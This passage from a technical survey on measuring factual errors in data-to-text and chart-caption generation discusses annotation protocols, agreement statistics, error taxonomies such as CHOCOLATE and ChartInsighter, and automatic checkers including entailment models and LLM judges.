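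| Attendance rose in 2023 because the museum opened a new wing. | Depends on what the annotators can find out | Not checkable: "because the museum opened a new wing" |
| Attendance has grown by half since 2021. | Context error | Misleading |

The third sentence can be made true with a single correction, either by changing "2024" to "2023" or by changing "every year" to "in most years". For such ties, the 2021 instructions put number errors before word errors, so an annotator following them would mark "2024". Someone using the simpler scheme would more naturally mark the false claim itself, so the two annotators would mark different words for the same problem.

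To check the claim about the new wing, annotators following the basketball protocol would consult sources other than the table. They would mark nothing if the claim is true, a word error if it is false, and "not checkable" if they cannot tell. The text therefore has three errors under that protocol if the claim is true and four otherwise. Under the simpler scheme, it has four either way.

If the table's figure for 2023 were a typo, an annotator who discovered this would have to mark the 64,300 in the first sentence as an error under the basketball protocol but not under Kasner and Dušek's scheme.

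### Borderline cases

Many disagreements come from questions that the category definitions leave open. Rounding is the easiest of these to settle with a written rule. The guidelines in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) allow a weather forecast to give a temperature of 10.71 °C either exactly or as 11 °C. Annotators must still decide some cases themselves, such as whether "about 60,000 visitors" is close enough to 64,300.

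Annotators have to do calculations to check whether some inferences are valid. For example, to check a half-time score in a basketball summary, an annotator has to add up the points from the first two quarters. Thomson and Reiter found that systems often made mistakes both in copying numbers and in calculating new ones.

Common knowledge is harder to mark, because annotators tend to accept what they already believe. Kasner and Dušek tell annotators to mark such facts as not checkable, as with the claim that the phone was produced in Finland. Under the 2025 guidelines, annotators skip any fact they are considering looking up with Google or ChatGPT, whereas Thomson and Reiter's annotators could look things up.

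Annotators also disagree about what words mean. Some took a basketball team's "frontcourt" to be three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether it had "done most of the damage". "Led" was also ambiguous, since a player can lead a team in points while a teammate has the better game overall. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because an annotator who thinks they know a word may not look it up. Kasner and colleagues avoid part of this problem by telling annotators to ignore subjective statements, such as that a phone is lightweight.

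Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may still count its errors differently. One report praised "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist, for 22 points off the bench. Two annotators changed the name to Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors in total. The third changed it to Lou Williams, which required more corrections to the statistics, and marked nine. The rule of preferring the fewest corrections favoured the version with seven, but Thomson and Reiter note that finding the shortest set is not trivial, and that it is unclear which version is "correct" in a larger sense.

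Span annotation does not suit omissions, because there are no words to mark. Kasner and colleagues recommend combining it with another method if omissions matter. *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (Huidrom, 2025) treats omission as an error type alongside addition and substitution. One of Huidrom's examples links marks on the input triples to marks on the text, which gives annotators a place to record a missing fact.

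### Measuring agreement

Agreement between annotators who work independently shows how much a result depends on who marked the errors. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical labels, but it is misleading when most of a text is correct, because two people who each mark a few words at random will still agree on the many words that both leave unmarked. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for more than two, correct for the agreement expected by chance.

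```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It needs a fixed list of items that every annotator labels. Kasner and colleagues explain that free span annotation has no such list, because annotators decide for themselves how many spans to mark and where each one begins and ends.

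Suppose two people annotate the museum text as follows.

| Sentence | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "57,200" | "57,200" |
| 3 | "rose every year" | "every year" |
| 4 | "because the museum opened a new wing" | "opened a new wing" |
| 5 | No mark | "has grown by half since 2021" |

The annotators agree on three errors and disagree on one. To calculate kappa, a researcher has to choose what counts as an item. If each of the 41 words is an item, the annotators agree on 31 of them, or 76%. Chance agreement is 58%, so kappa is 0.41. If each sentence is an item, they agree on four out of five, and kappa is 0.55. The annotations are the same in both calculations, so only the choice of item changes kappa.

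Overlap F1 compares the spans directly. The version that Kasner and colleagues use gives partial credit when two spans overlap.

```
precision = average share of each of A's spans that B also marked
recall    = average share of each of B's spans that A also marked
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

They measure the overlap in characters, but this example uses words for brevity. B marked all of A's first span, two of the three words in the second and four of the seven in the third, so precision is 0.75. A marked all of B's first three spans and none of the fourth, so recall is also 0.75, as is F1. The "hard" version counts an overlap only if the categories match, while the "soft" version ignores categories. If B had labelled the new wing as incorrect instead of not checkable, soft F1 would stay at 0.75 and hard F1 would fall to 0.53.

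Unlike F1, gamma corrects for chance and gives credit for spans that are close together without overlapping. It is calculated by finding the best way to pair up the two annotators' spans, measuring how much the pairs differ in position and category, and comparing the result with the difference expected by chance. Its maximum is 1, and it can fall below 0. It is undefined for a text in which one annotator found no errors, so Kasner and colleagues score those texts separately. They give a score of 1 if the other annotator also marked nothing, and a lower score the more errors the other annotator marked.

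Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa. It works with any number of annotators and can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

```
alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement
```

Some measures of agreement between annotators treat error counts of one and two as a smaller disagreement than counts of one and five. Some studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which shows whether two annotators' counts rise and fall together. It ignores differences in strictness, so if one annotator always marks exactly twice as many errors as another, their correlation is still 1.

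### How far annotators agree

In the basketball study, Thomson and Reiter report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for the type of error, after correcting marks that broke the rules. This agreement looks high, but their detailed counts show a weakness that the kappa doesn't reflect.

| Majority category | Errors | All three annotators chose it | One annotator marked no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 (67%) | 42 (23%) |
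| Name | 105 | 75 (71%) | 21 (20%) |
| Word | 80 | 29 (36%) | 27 (34%) |
| Context | 19 | 7 (37%) | 9 (47%) |
| All errors, including rarer types | 418 | 237 (57%) | 117 (28%) |

The three annotators were better at naming an error's type than at finding the error. For 117 of the 418 errors, one of them marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that most were real errors that the annotator had missed. Recalculating kappa from their counts gives 0.79 only if these missing marks are left out. If "no error" counts as a label, kappa falls to about 0.58.

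Three annotators are also better than one. If every error were equally easy to miss, and the annotators missed errors independently, the counts would imply that each annotator missed about 11% of the errors, but that only about 4% were missed by at least two of the three. The true share is probably larger, because several people are likely to miss the same subtle error.

In Kasner and Dušek's study, a pair of annotators marked the same 100 texts. The correlation between them depended heavily on the level of detail:

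| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whether each word is part of an error | 0.36 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.53 |
| Average number of errors in each domain | 0.85 |

Better-trained annotators show the same pattern. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used nearly the same four categories and had three researchers from the project annotate 240 texts. The texts came from four systems given the same 60 inputs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha. A token is a word or part of a word.

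| Category | Tokens | Errors per text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The researchers agreed well on incorrect facts when comparing averages for whole systems, but only moderately when counting errors in single texts. They disagreed over tokens partly because they started spans in different places, such as at "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" or "5000 mAh". Averaging did not improve agreement on "not checkable", which could mean that some annotators were consistently stricter than others. For "misleading", agreement was no better than chance at any level.

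Kasner and colleagues screened crowdworkers more strictly than the 2024 study had. They gave 230 people a tutorial and a test on five texts. The 50 who passed had an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations, and 45 of them went on to annotate 1,200 texts. The researchers did not agree closely among themselves either. When seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was 0.444 and their average gamma was 0.399.

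The researchers then rechecked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks.

| Judgement | Marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the crowdworkers' marks were fully correct, although about two thirds pointed to some real problem. For the language models in the same study, the researchers drew equal numbers of marks from each category. If they did the same for this recheck, rare and subjective categories have too much weight, and the share of correct marks across the whole dataset could be higher. The recheck also relied on the researchers' own judgement, and the seven who annotated the shared texts often disagreed, so another team might have reached a different figure. The researchers checked only marks that the crowdworkers had made, so the table leaves out every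 error the crowdworkers missed.

### Human labels as a gold standard

In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data to text* (2023), Reiter, one of the protocol's designers, ranked it well above every alternative he knew of, at least for complex data and texts. His ranking applies to the majority judgement of three screened annotators who each spend about 25 minutes on a text, so it doesn't justify equally trusting the marks of one crowdworker who spends two minutes.

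Mistakes in human labels can distort tests of automatic checkers. If researchers scored a perfect checker against crowd labels like the ones in the recheck, it would appear to miss at least 29% of the errors, because that share of the human marks was wrong. It would also appear to raise a false alarm whenever it found an error that the crowdworker had overlooked. A low score can therefore reflect mistakes by the checker, the people or both. Kasner and colleagues found that language models' marks were about as accurate as the crowdworkers'.

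A reviewer of their paper suggested that such low accuracy might be a fundamental flaw in span annotation. They replied that detailed feedback on where a text goes wrong is worth the extra noise. That defence is reasonable if a developer uses the marks to find problems and then checks each one, but weaker if the marks are treated as the correct answers.

Human labels are easier to justify when the aim is to compare averages. If an annotator's count is typically off by two errors per text, in either direction at random, the average over 100 texts will typically be off by 0.2. This is why the correlation in Kasner and Dušek's study rises from 0.36 for words to 0.85 for domains. They conclude that annotators generally agree on how accurate a set of texts is, even when they differ on spans and categories. Song and colleagues likewise argue that disagreement over exact words does not undermine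 their ranking of systems.

Annotators can more easily reach high agreement on average error counts when the groups of texts they compare are very different. In Kasner and Dušek's study, weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each and descriptions of Wikidata entities about one, so even two careless annotators would probably agree on which domain had more errors. In Song and colleagues' study, average errors in ice hockey reports ranged from 0.22 for one system to 4.47 for another. Neither result shows that annotators could reliably tell apart two systems with, say, 1.0 and 1.2 errors per text.

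Averaging does not correct mistakes that annotators share. If they all overlook a third of the errors, the average will be a third too low however many texts they read. The ranking of systems is reliable only if the annotators overlook a similar share of each system's errors. They may not, because some errors are harder to see. In the basketball reports, one of the three annotators missed nearly half of the context errors but less than a quarter of the number errors. A system that makes fewer number errors and more context errors will therefore look somewhat better than it is. One of the three basketball systems had this pattern of errors, but the effect was too small to explain its lead.

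Using more texts does not solve the problem for misleading statements, because the three researchers agreed only at chance level even on whole systems. Whether the sentence about the museum growing by half counts as an error may depend mainly on who reads it.

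## How people mark errors in chart captions

Annotators often have to read the data off a chart before they can check its caption. They match colours to a legend, estimate values from an axis and decide whether a line is steep enough for the words that describe it. Studies of chart captions also tend to use simpler labels, with annotators recording which types of error each sentence contains rather than marking the exact words that are wrong.

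### What a chart adds to the work

A caption for a chart with several lines can give a correct value but attach it to the wrong line. To notice this, the annotator has to find the line's colour in the legend and follow it across the chart, which is hard if two colours are similar. VisText mostly avoids this problem because its charts have only one data series, and Tang and colleagues discarded any that were hard to read, such as those with similar colours. Error counts from VisText therefore leave out some of the most difficult cases.

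Captions also contain claims about the drawing itself, such as which colour stands for which group. These claims cannot be checked against the data table, because it does not contain the colours. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* reports a manual check of such claims in 200 summaries from each of three models. OpenAI's GPT-4V referred to visual features in 189 summaries, and 80 of these references contained errors, often about colour. Google's Gemini made 24 errors but referred to visual features in only 25 summaries, so nearly all of its references may have been wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku made seven errors in 50 such summaries.

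Annotators have to estimate values that the chart does not print and judge whether the words for a slope fit the line. In *What Is the Difference Between a Mountain and a Molehill?*, Bromley and Setlur (2023) asked 67 people to drag words such as "soaring", "gradual" and "plateau" onto 16 line charts. Each chart had seven segments with slopes between −3 and 3. On average, participants used "soaring" for steeper rises than "taking off", and "tanking" for steeper falls than "slumping". Adjectives made a large difference. The average slope for "taking off" was 0.7 with "gradual" and 2.7 with "quick".

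These results suggest that people rank such words in a similar order. But an annotator cannot tell from an average at what point "gradual" becomes an error.

### From whole summaries to types of error

Some early checks of chart summaries labelled each summary as a whole. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues examined 50 summaries from each of two existing systems before trying to improve on them. For the older system, 22 summaries had intrinsic hallucinations and 13 had extrinsic ones. For the newer system, which used T5, the counts were four and 11. The newer system contradicted its charts much less often, but the labels do not show whether it made fewer errors in numbers, names or trends.

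Tang and colleagues split 176 captions from one of their own models into 375 statements and sorted the errors by type. The most common factual mistake, with 86 cases, was an identity error, in which the caption describes a real feature of the data but assigns it to the wrong category or date. For bar charts, the captions often described the second-highest bar as the highest. There were also 32 trends in the wrong direction, 12 wrong values and 4 errors about how fast or how steadily something changed. The model received a text list of the chart's elements instead of the image, which may be why it got so few values wrong.

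### The CHOCOLATE study

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, applied a similar set of error types on a much larger scale. They first released the study in 2023, and called the resulting dataset CHOCOLATE. It covers six captioning systems of three kinds:

- GPT-4V and Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, are general vision-language models.
- DePlot with GPT-4 is a pipeline in which one model turns the chart into a table and a language model writes the caption from that table.
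- ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart are smaller models that researchers had trained specifically for charts.

Each system captioned about 100 charts from VisText and about 100 from the Pew part of Chart-to-Text. Annotators then read the captions one sentence at a time and marked each sentence with none, one or several of seven error types. The examples below apply the types to the museum chart, where attendance rises from 41,200 in 2021 to 64,300 in 2023 and then falls to 61,800.

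| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | In 2022 the museum had 57,200 visitors. |
| Label | A name, category or date | Attendance was highest in 2024. |
| Trend | The direction of a change | Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024. |
| Magnitude | The size or steadiness of a change | Attendance fell sharply in 2024. |
| Out-of-context | Content that is not in the chart | Attendance rose in 2023 because the museum opened a new wing. |
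| Nonsense | The sentence makes no sense | The most popular visitor was 2023. |
| Grammatical | The grammar | Attendance were highest in 2023. |

Value, label, trend and magnitude errors contradict the chart, so they are intrinsic hallucinations. Out-of-context errors are extrinsic hallucinations. Nonsense and grammatical errors are mainly problems with the writing. None of the seven types covers statements that are true but misleading, such as the claim that attendance has grown by half since 2021, so annotators would not mark them as errors.

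Some errors fit two types. In "In 2022 the museum had 64,300 visitors", the error could be the number or the year. Tang and colleagues counted such cases as identity errors, which correspond to label errors here. A study with the opposite rule would report more value errors for the same captions.

Of the 5,323 sentences, 2,762 contained a factual error, as did 974 of the 1,187 captions. Among captions from GPT-4V and Bard, 81.27% contained an error. The percentages and averages in this table are calculated from the counts published with the dataset.

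| Systems | Captions | Sentences per caption | Sentences with errors | Captions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and Bard | 395 | 7.5 | 43% | 81% |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 196 | 5.0 | 48% | 86% |
| ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart | 596 | 2.3 | 74% | 81% |
| All | 1,187 | 4.5 | 52% | 82% |

The general vision-language models made errors in a much smaller share of their sentences than the specialised models did, but the share of their captions containing an error was no lower. Their captions had about three times as many sentences, which gave them more chances to make at least one mistake. All six systems are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of caption length applies to newer models too.

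Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.63 for agreement between annotators, a level researchers usually describe as substantial. If annotators only had to decide whether each sentence was wrong, and about half were, this kappa would mean they agreed on roughly four sentences in five. The remaining disagreement is large enough to matter when two systems have similar scores.

Another manual check found a far lower error rate for GPT-4V. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* reports factual errors in 5% of GPT-4V's summaries, against 16% for Claude 3 Haiku and 27% for Gemini, based on 100 samples. GPT-4V can hardly have improved that much in a few months. The 5% also cannot include all the mistakes about colours and other visual features, since the same study found 80 of those in 189 summaries. When the evaluators checked answers to open-ended questions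 about charts, a related task, they looked only for contradictions with the human-written answer. If they judged the summaries the same way, they would have missed errors about anything the human writer did not mention. Huang and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, checked every sentence against the chart.

### Why the ranking depended on the charts

The specialised models did better on VisText, and the vision-language models did better on the Pew charts. Huang and colleagues suggest that printed values explain this. Pew charts often show the number next to each bar or point, so a model good at reading text in images can copy it. VisText charts usually require the model to work out values from the height of a bar or line, which the specialised models had learned to do. The comparison cannot confirm this hypothesis because the two collections differ in other ways too. For example, the VisText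 charts are simpler.

A later experiment supports part of the explanation. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* tested GPT-4V and Gemini on questions about charts after the printed values were removed. Both models became much less accurate, especially GPT-4V, which often declined to answer. The models did better when the top of a bar was close to a labelled point on the axis, which suggests that they had trouble estimating values between labels. The experiment tested answers to questions, not captions, and did not test whether specialised models cope better without printed values.

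A model can write a wrong caption even when the values are printed on the figure, because it also has to match each number to the right part of the figure. *TerraArt* (2026) tests this with maps and charts in which the nearest printed number can belong to a different line. Nine of 12 models scored below chance on these cases, including GPT-6 Luna, which was right about 21% of the time. They apparently read the numbers correctly but used the nearest one. The study excludes ordinary line charts because the effect disappeared in a control test on them, so the result may not apply to Pew charts. It still shows why an annotator cannot accept a number just because it appears somewhere in the figure.

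### ChartInsighter and time-series charts

CHOCOLATE has one category for errors in the direction of a trend and one for errors in its size. In *ChartInsighter*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed more detailed categories for line charts with many peaks, which allow more kinds of mistake. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to summarise 20 time-series charts and found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences. Four of the researchers sorted the errors independently and then agreed on ten types.

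| Type | Typical problem | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detail omission | Leaves out an important turning point or a whole line | 22.1% |
| Trend direction | Describes a fall as a rise, or the reverse | 22.1% |
| Extremum | Calls an ordinary peak the maximum | 12.6% |
| Junk description | Is too vague or lists pointless values | 12.1% |
| Multidimensional trend | Confuses how two lines relate | 10.0% |
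| Proportion perception | Calls a small fluctuation significant | 9.1% |
| Range | Gives the wrong start or end of a trend | 4.0% |
| Cyclicality | Sees a repeating pattern where there is none | 3.5% |
| Numerical value | Gives or calculates a wrong number | 3.0% |
| Stability | Calls a fluctuating line stable, or the reverse | 1.5% |

About a third of these errors are omissions or junk descriptions, most of which are failures of coverage or style rather than unsupported statements. Wang and colleagues still count them as hallucinations, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of other studies. They also warn against reading too much into the low share of numerical errors, because the models rarely included results that needed a calculation and so had few opportunities to get one wrong.

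Instead of chart images, the models received the data table and a specification in Vega-Lite, a format that describes in text how to draw a chart. The errors therefore come from interpreting and describing data, not from misreading colours or axes.

Wang and colleagues used these categories to design ChartInsighter, a system that writes summaries in three stages. GPT-4 fills several roles, which they call agents, and ordinary programs do the calculations.

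1. One agent describes each line separately. To help it, a program divides the line at its important peaks and troughs, merges stretches with little variation and calculates statistics for each part. Another agent compares the lines three times and keeps the most consistent answer, while a program checks whether the lines cross and which one is higher.
2. A writing agent drafts the summary. The comparing agent looks for missing observations, and the writing agent adds them. This continues for up to five rounds, though two or three are usually enough.
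3. GPT-4 looks again at statements about maxima, minima and the size of changes, and corrects any that do not hold for the whole chart.

The last stage is necessary because the first splits the data into parts, and the highest value in one part may not be the highest overall. In one example, a draft gave Apple's maximum share price as 1.48, and the check changed it to 3.38. The median time to produce a summary was 87 seconds.

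To test ChartInsighter, Wang and colleagues collected 75 line charts, 25 at each of three levels of complexity. They compared its summaries with those from plain GPT-4 and from VL2NL, an earlier method that also starts from a Vega-Lite specification. Six people with a background in data visualisation checked each sentence for the ten types of error. Including the human-edited reference summaries, the collection contains 2,693 sentences. Wang and colleagues calculated the hallucination rate as the number of errors divided by the number of sentences.

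| System | Errors per sentence | Average human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| VL2NL | 1.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 2.86 |
| ChartInsighter | 0.14 | 3.79 |

Because ChartInsighter is built on GPT-4, the fall from 0.48 to 0.14 is evidence that the extra steps helped. It is less clear how much of the improvement is in faithfulness. Omission was a frequent error in GPT-4's summaries and the most common one in VL2NL's. VL2NL describes only a chart's construction and basic statistics, so annotators marked it down for leaving out trends it was not designed to report. It also made calculation errors and included irrelevant remarks, such as the name of the data file. The gaps between the systems would probably be smaller if the rate excluded omissions and irrelevant remarks.

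The test also favours ChartInsighter because the tool's designers first listed the common errors, then built steps to prevent most of them, and then scored all three systems with the same list. This is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but a system designed around a different list might have done better on errors that this one leaves out.

### The sentence as the unit

Both studies asked annotators to label sentences, as Krichene and colleagues did for chart summaries. Labels for whole captions are too coarse for long texts. In CHOCOLATE, four out of five captions had an error, so a caption label would not distinguish one with a single wrong date from one that was wrong throughout. Sentence labels also avoid the disagreements in span annotation about where an error begins and ends, and they provide the fixed list of items that kappa needs. They are convenient for testing automatic checkers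 such as Huang and colleagues' ChartVE, which takes a chart and one sentence at a time.

The main disadvantage of labeling whole sentences is that sentences contain different amounts of information. If annotators only mark whether a sentence is wrong, two errors in one sentence count as one. Longer sentences are also more likely to be wrong. If every claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a sentence with one claim has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a sentence with four has a 34% chance.

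As a result, a writer can change the error rate by joining or splitting sentences. Three of the five sentences in the original museum text are wrong by CHOCOLATE's categories: the one with the wrong number, the one with the wrong trend and the one that mentions the new wing. The table shows how the error rate changes if the writer joins some of the sentences with "and" but changes nothing else.

| Version of the text | Wrong sentences | Errors per sentence |
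|---|---|---|
| Original five sentences | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Three wrong sentences joined | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1.00 |
| Two correct sentences joined | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.75 |

The three texts make the same claims, but joining the sentences that contain errors nearly halves the share of wrong sentences and raises the number of errors per sentence, which is the measure ChartInsighter uses. CHOCOLATE lists the error types in each sentence, so its data keep some of the detail missing from the overall count of 2,762 wrong sentences.

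Sentences can also depend on each other. Annotators can't check "It declined the following year" without knowing what "it" is and which year came before. They can work this out if they see the whole caption, but a label on that one sentence does not show whether the mistake is there or in the sentence it depends on.

Splitting a text into single claims, as Tang and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem with length. In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this approach for more complex scientific charts. They split 16 descriptions into 938 claims, nearly 60 per description, and two of the researchers labelled each claim by looking at the chart. But splitting can remove the words that make a statement wrong. When a language model did the splitting, it sometimes reduced "significantly increase" to "increases". If the chart shows only a slight rise, the shortened claim is true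 even though the original statement is false.

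## Automatic checks against the data

Careful human annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for programs to do it instead. This section covers reference-free metrics, which compare the text with the data and need no human-written example. Early metrics used entailment models or detectors trained to recognise marked errors. More recent ones prompt a general language model to find the errors or to write code that tests each statement.

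### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of ordinary text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. The data must therefore first be turned into sentences. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, did this with simple templates, then tested entailment in both directions between those sentences and the generated text.

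1. Write each triple as a sentence. For example, (Blue Spice, area, riverside) becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside."
2. To find omissions, use the generated text as the premise and each data sentence in turn as the hypothesis. Any data sentence that the text does not entail is an omission.
3. To find hallucinations, join all the data sentences into one premise and use the generated text as the hypothesis. If the data do not entail the text, the text contains a hallucination.

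A test passes if entailment is the most probable of the three relations. In one example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that this text entails the location, but 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so the second fact counts as an omission. In the other direction, the model gave a probability of 0.11 that the data entail the text, because the data do not mention children.

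The method labels each text as correct or as having an omission, a hallucination, or both. The second step shows which fact is missing, but the third produces only one result for the whole text, so the five-sentence museum text would fail without any sign of which sentences were wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues avoided this problem when cleaning their training data by testing each sentence separately. The omission test is also valid only if the text should express every fact in the data. For tasks where the writer selects facts, Dušek and Kasner recommend testing only for hallucinations, unless the selected facts are known.

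In the tests, the entailment method used RoBERTa, a language model already trained for entailment, without further training. One test used 2,230 WebNLG outputs that crowdworkers had rated. The other used 13,230 restaurant descriptions from the E2E dataset, already checked by a script written by hand for that dataset. The table shows how often the method agreed with these earlier judgements on whether a text had any error.

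| Data | Compared with | A template for each property | One template for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | Crowd ratings | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| E2E | Handwritten script | 93.3% | 87.4% |

Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the earlier judgements. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. In the WebNLG sample, the entailment method was right in 42 cases and the crowdworkers in 51. Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes were low ratings for accurate texts that were badly written. On the restaurant data, the method was right in 45 cases and the script in 34. If the WebNLG sample is representative, and the method and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, the method's true accuracy on WebNLG was about 87%.

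The method's most common mistakes involved paraphrases, such as rejecting "cheap" for a price below £20 and "adult only" for a restaurant that is not family-friendly. Clumsy templates also caused false alarms, including one that produced "was United States" for a person's nationality. On restaurant texts labelled by experts, accuracy was 97.8% for the output of one generation system but 70.0% for human-written descriptions, whose wording varies more. The lower figure may better predict how the method would do on text from current language models, whose wording also varies.

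The method also has difficulty with calculations because it has no separate step for arithmetic. To reject "Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024", the model would have to compare four numbers spread over four data sentences. Dušek and Kasner left long texts to future work. Researchers are still developing entailment checkers. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* describes one that maps entailment and contradiction between the source and the output, then uses relations within the text to correct its predictions. It beat other methods that need no training by five percentage points, though the test was not specific to data-to-text generation.

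### Detectors trained on marked errors

A detector can learn to mark individual words from examples of marked errors. In 2021, Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task, a competition on common data, to compare such methods. Participants could train their systems on 60 of the annotated basketball reports, and the organisers tested the systems on 30 others, which contained 622 errors. Recall is the share of these errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its marks that matched a human annotator's.

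The best automatic system came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe how it works:

1. A rule-based program writes sentences stating facts that follow from the game data.
2. For each sentence in the report, the system selects the fact sentences closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model, fine-tuned on annotated reports and artificial errors, reads the sentence with the selected facts and marks the wrong words.

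For the museum, the first step might produce "The museum had 52,700 visitors in 2022" and "Attendance fell from 2023 to 2024". Given these sentences along with the generated text, the detector would no longer have to do the arithmetic itself.

| Automatic system | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
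| Laval University, without its human annotator | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The winning system found 75% of the wrong names and 78% of the wrong numbers, but only 51% of the wrong words. It found no context errors, because it checked one sentence at a time and these errors depend on the surrounding sentences.

All the automatic systems missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 were simple, such as statistics credited to the wrong player. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, such as the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases, the report called someone the "only other" player to reach a certain score, which a checker can verify only by counting all such players and reading the earlier sentences. Checking another 11 required data from outside the game, and the last six were wrong descriptions of groups of players.

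Thomson and Reiter warned that these harder errors, 14% of the total in 2021, could become more common as systems made fewer simple ones. A checker's recall on old texts may therefore overstate its recall on new ones. The winning design would also need new rules for deriving facts and a new set of annotated texts before it could check writing on another subject, such as weather forecasts.

### Language models as judges

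An LLM judge needs only written instructions, so the same program can check basketball reports, forecasts and phone descriptions. Its input is the data, the generated text, a list of error categories and guidelines. Kasner and Dušek used GPT-4 this way as their second evaluator and gave it the same four error categories as their crowdworkers.

Song and colleagues published a full prompt of this kind. They ask the judge to find every error in the text and give one worked example, a description of an Indian actor that contains five errors. Under the notes on borderline cases at the end, the judge should ignore omissions, rounded values and small spelling differences, count repeated content as one error, and mark no more than ten words at a time.

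The judge returns its marks in JSON, a text format that other programs can read easily. For the museum text, a good answer would look like this:

```json
{"errors": [
  {"reason": "The table gives 52,700 for 2022",
   "text": "57,200", "type": 0},
  {"reason": "Attendance fell in 2024",
   "text": "rose every year", "type": 0},
  {"reason": "The table does not mention a new wing",
   "text": "because the museum opened a new wing", "type": 1},
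  {"reason": "Hides the fall in the latest year",
   "text": "has grown by half", "type": 2}
]}
```

The types are 0 for incorrect, 1 for not checkable, 2 for misleading and 3 for other. The reason comes first because a language model writes from left to right, so its explanation can influence which words it marks. Kasner and Dušek had the impression that this made the marks more precise, but did not test it systematically.

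Another program then has to find the marked words in the text. Kasner and Dušek's version searches for each quoted phrase in order, starting from the end of the last match. If a phrase is short, the program can highlight the wrong occurrence. For example, "2023" occurs in the first and fourth sentences of the museum text. If the judge's first mark is the "2023" in the fourth sentence, the program will instead highlight the one in the first, which is not an error. A longer quotation avoids the problem.

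Long answers from the judge can also break off before the end. Song and colleagues' program then keeps the last part that is still valid JSON. This prevents a crash, but the program misses any errors the judge would have listed later, so the text looks more faithful than it is.

### Agreement between GPT-4 and crowdworkers

Kasner and Dušek compared GPT-4's marks with their crowdworkers' marks on 2,000 texts. The last column repeats the agreement between two crowdworkers for comparison.

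| What they compared | GPT-4 and crowdworkers | Two crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each word is part of an error | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Average number of errors in each domain | 0.93 | 0.85 |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers each marked about 21% of all words, but they gave the same label to only 6.3% of all words. This figure is the sum over the four categories and excludes words that both marked but labelled differently. Random marking at the same rates would give an overlap of about 1.8%, so the agreement is above chance but low. About 70% of the words that GPT-4 marked did not get the same label from the crowdworkers.

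The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the domains differ so much in difficulty. The same is true of the crowdworkers' 0.85. Kasner and Dušek also counted each error category separately, so part of the 0.93 may only reflect that both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers found more wrong facts than style problems.

GPT-4 ranked the four models that wrote the texts in the same order as the crowdworkers did, but it found more errors in every model's texts. The crowdworkers found an average of 1.39 errors in texts by GPT-3.5 and 3.85 in texts by Mistral, nearly three times as many. GPT-4 found 2.42 and 4.12, only 1.7 times as many. The gap a study reports between the models would therefore depend heavily on which evaluator it used.

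### Language models and crowdworkers in 2025

In 2025, Kasner and colleagues compared six model judges with people. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All six date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to the best current judges.

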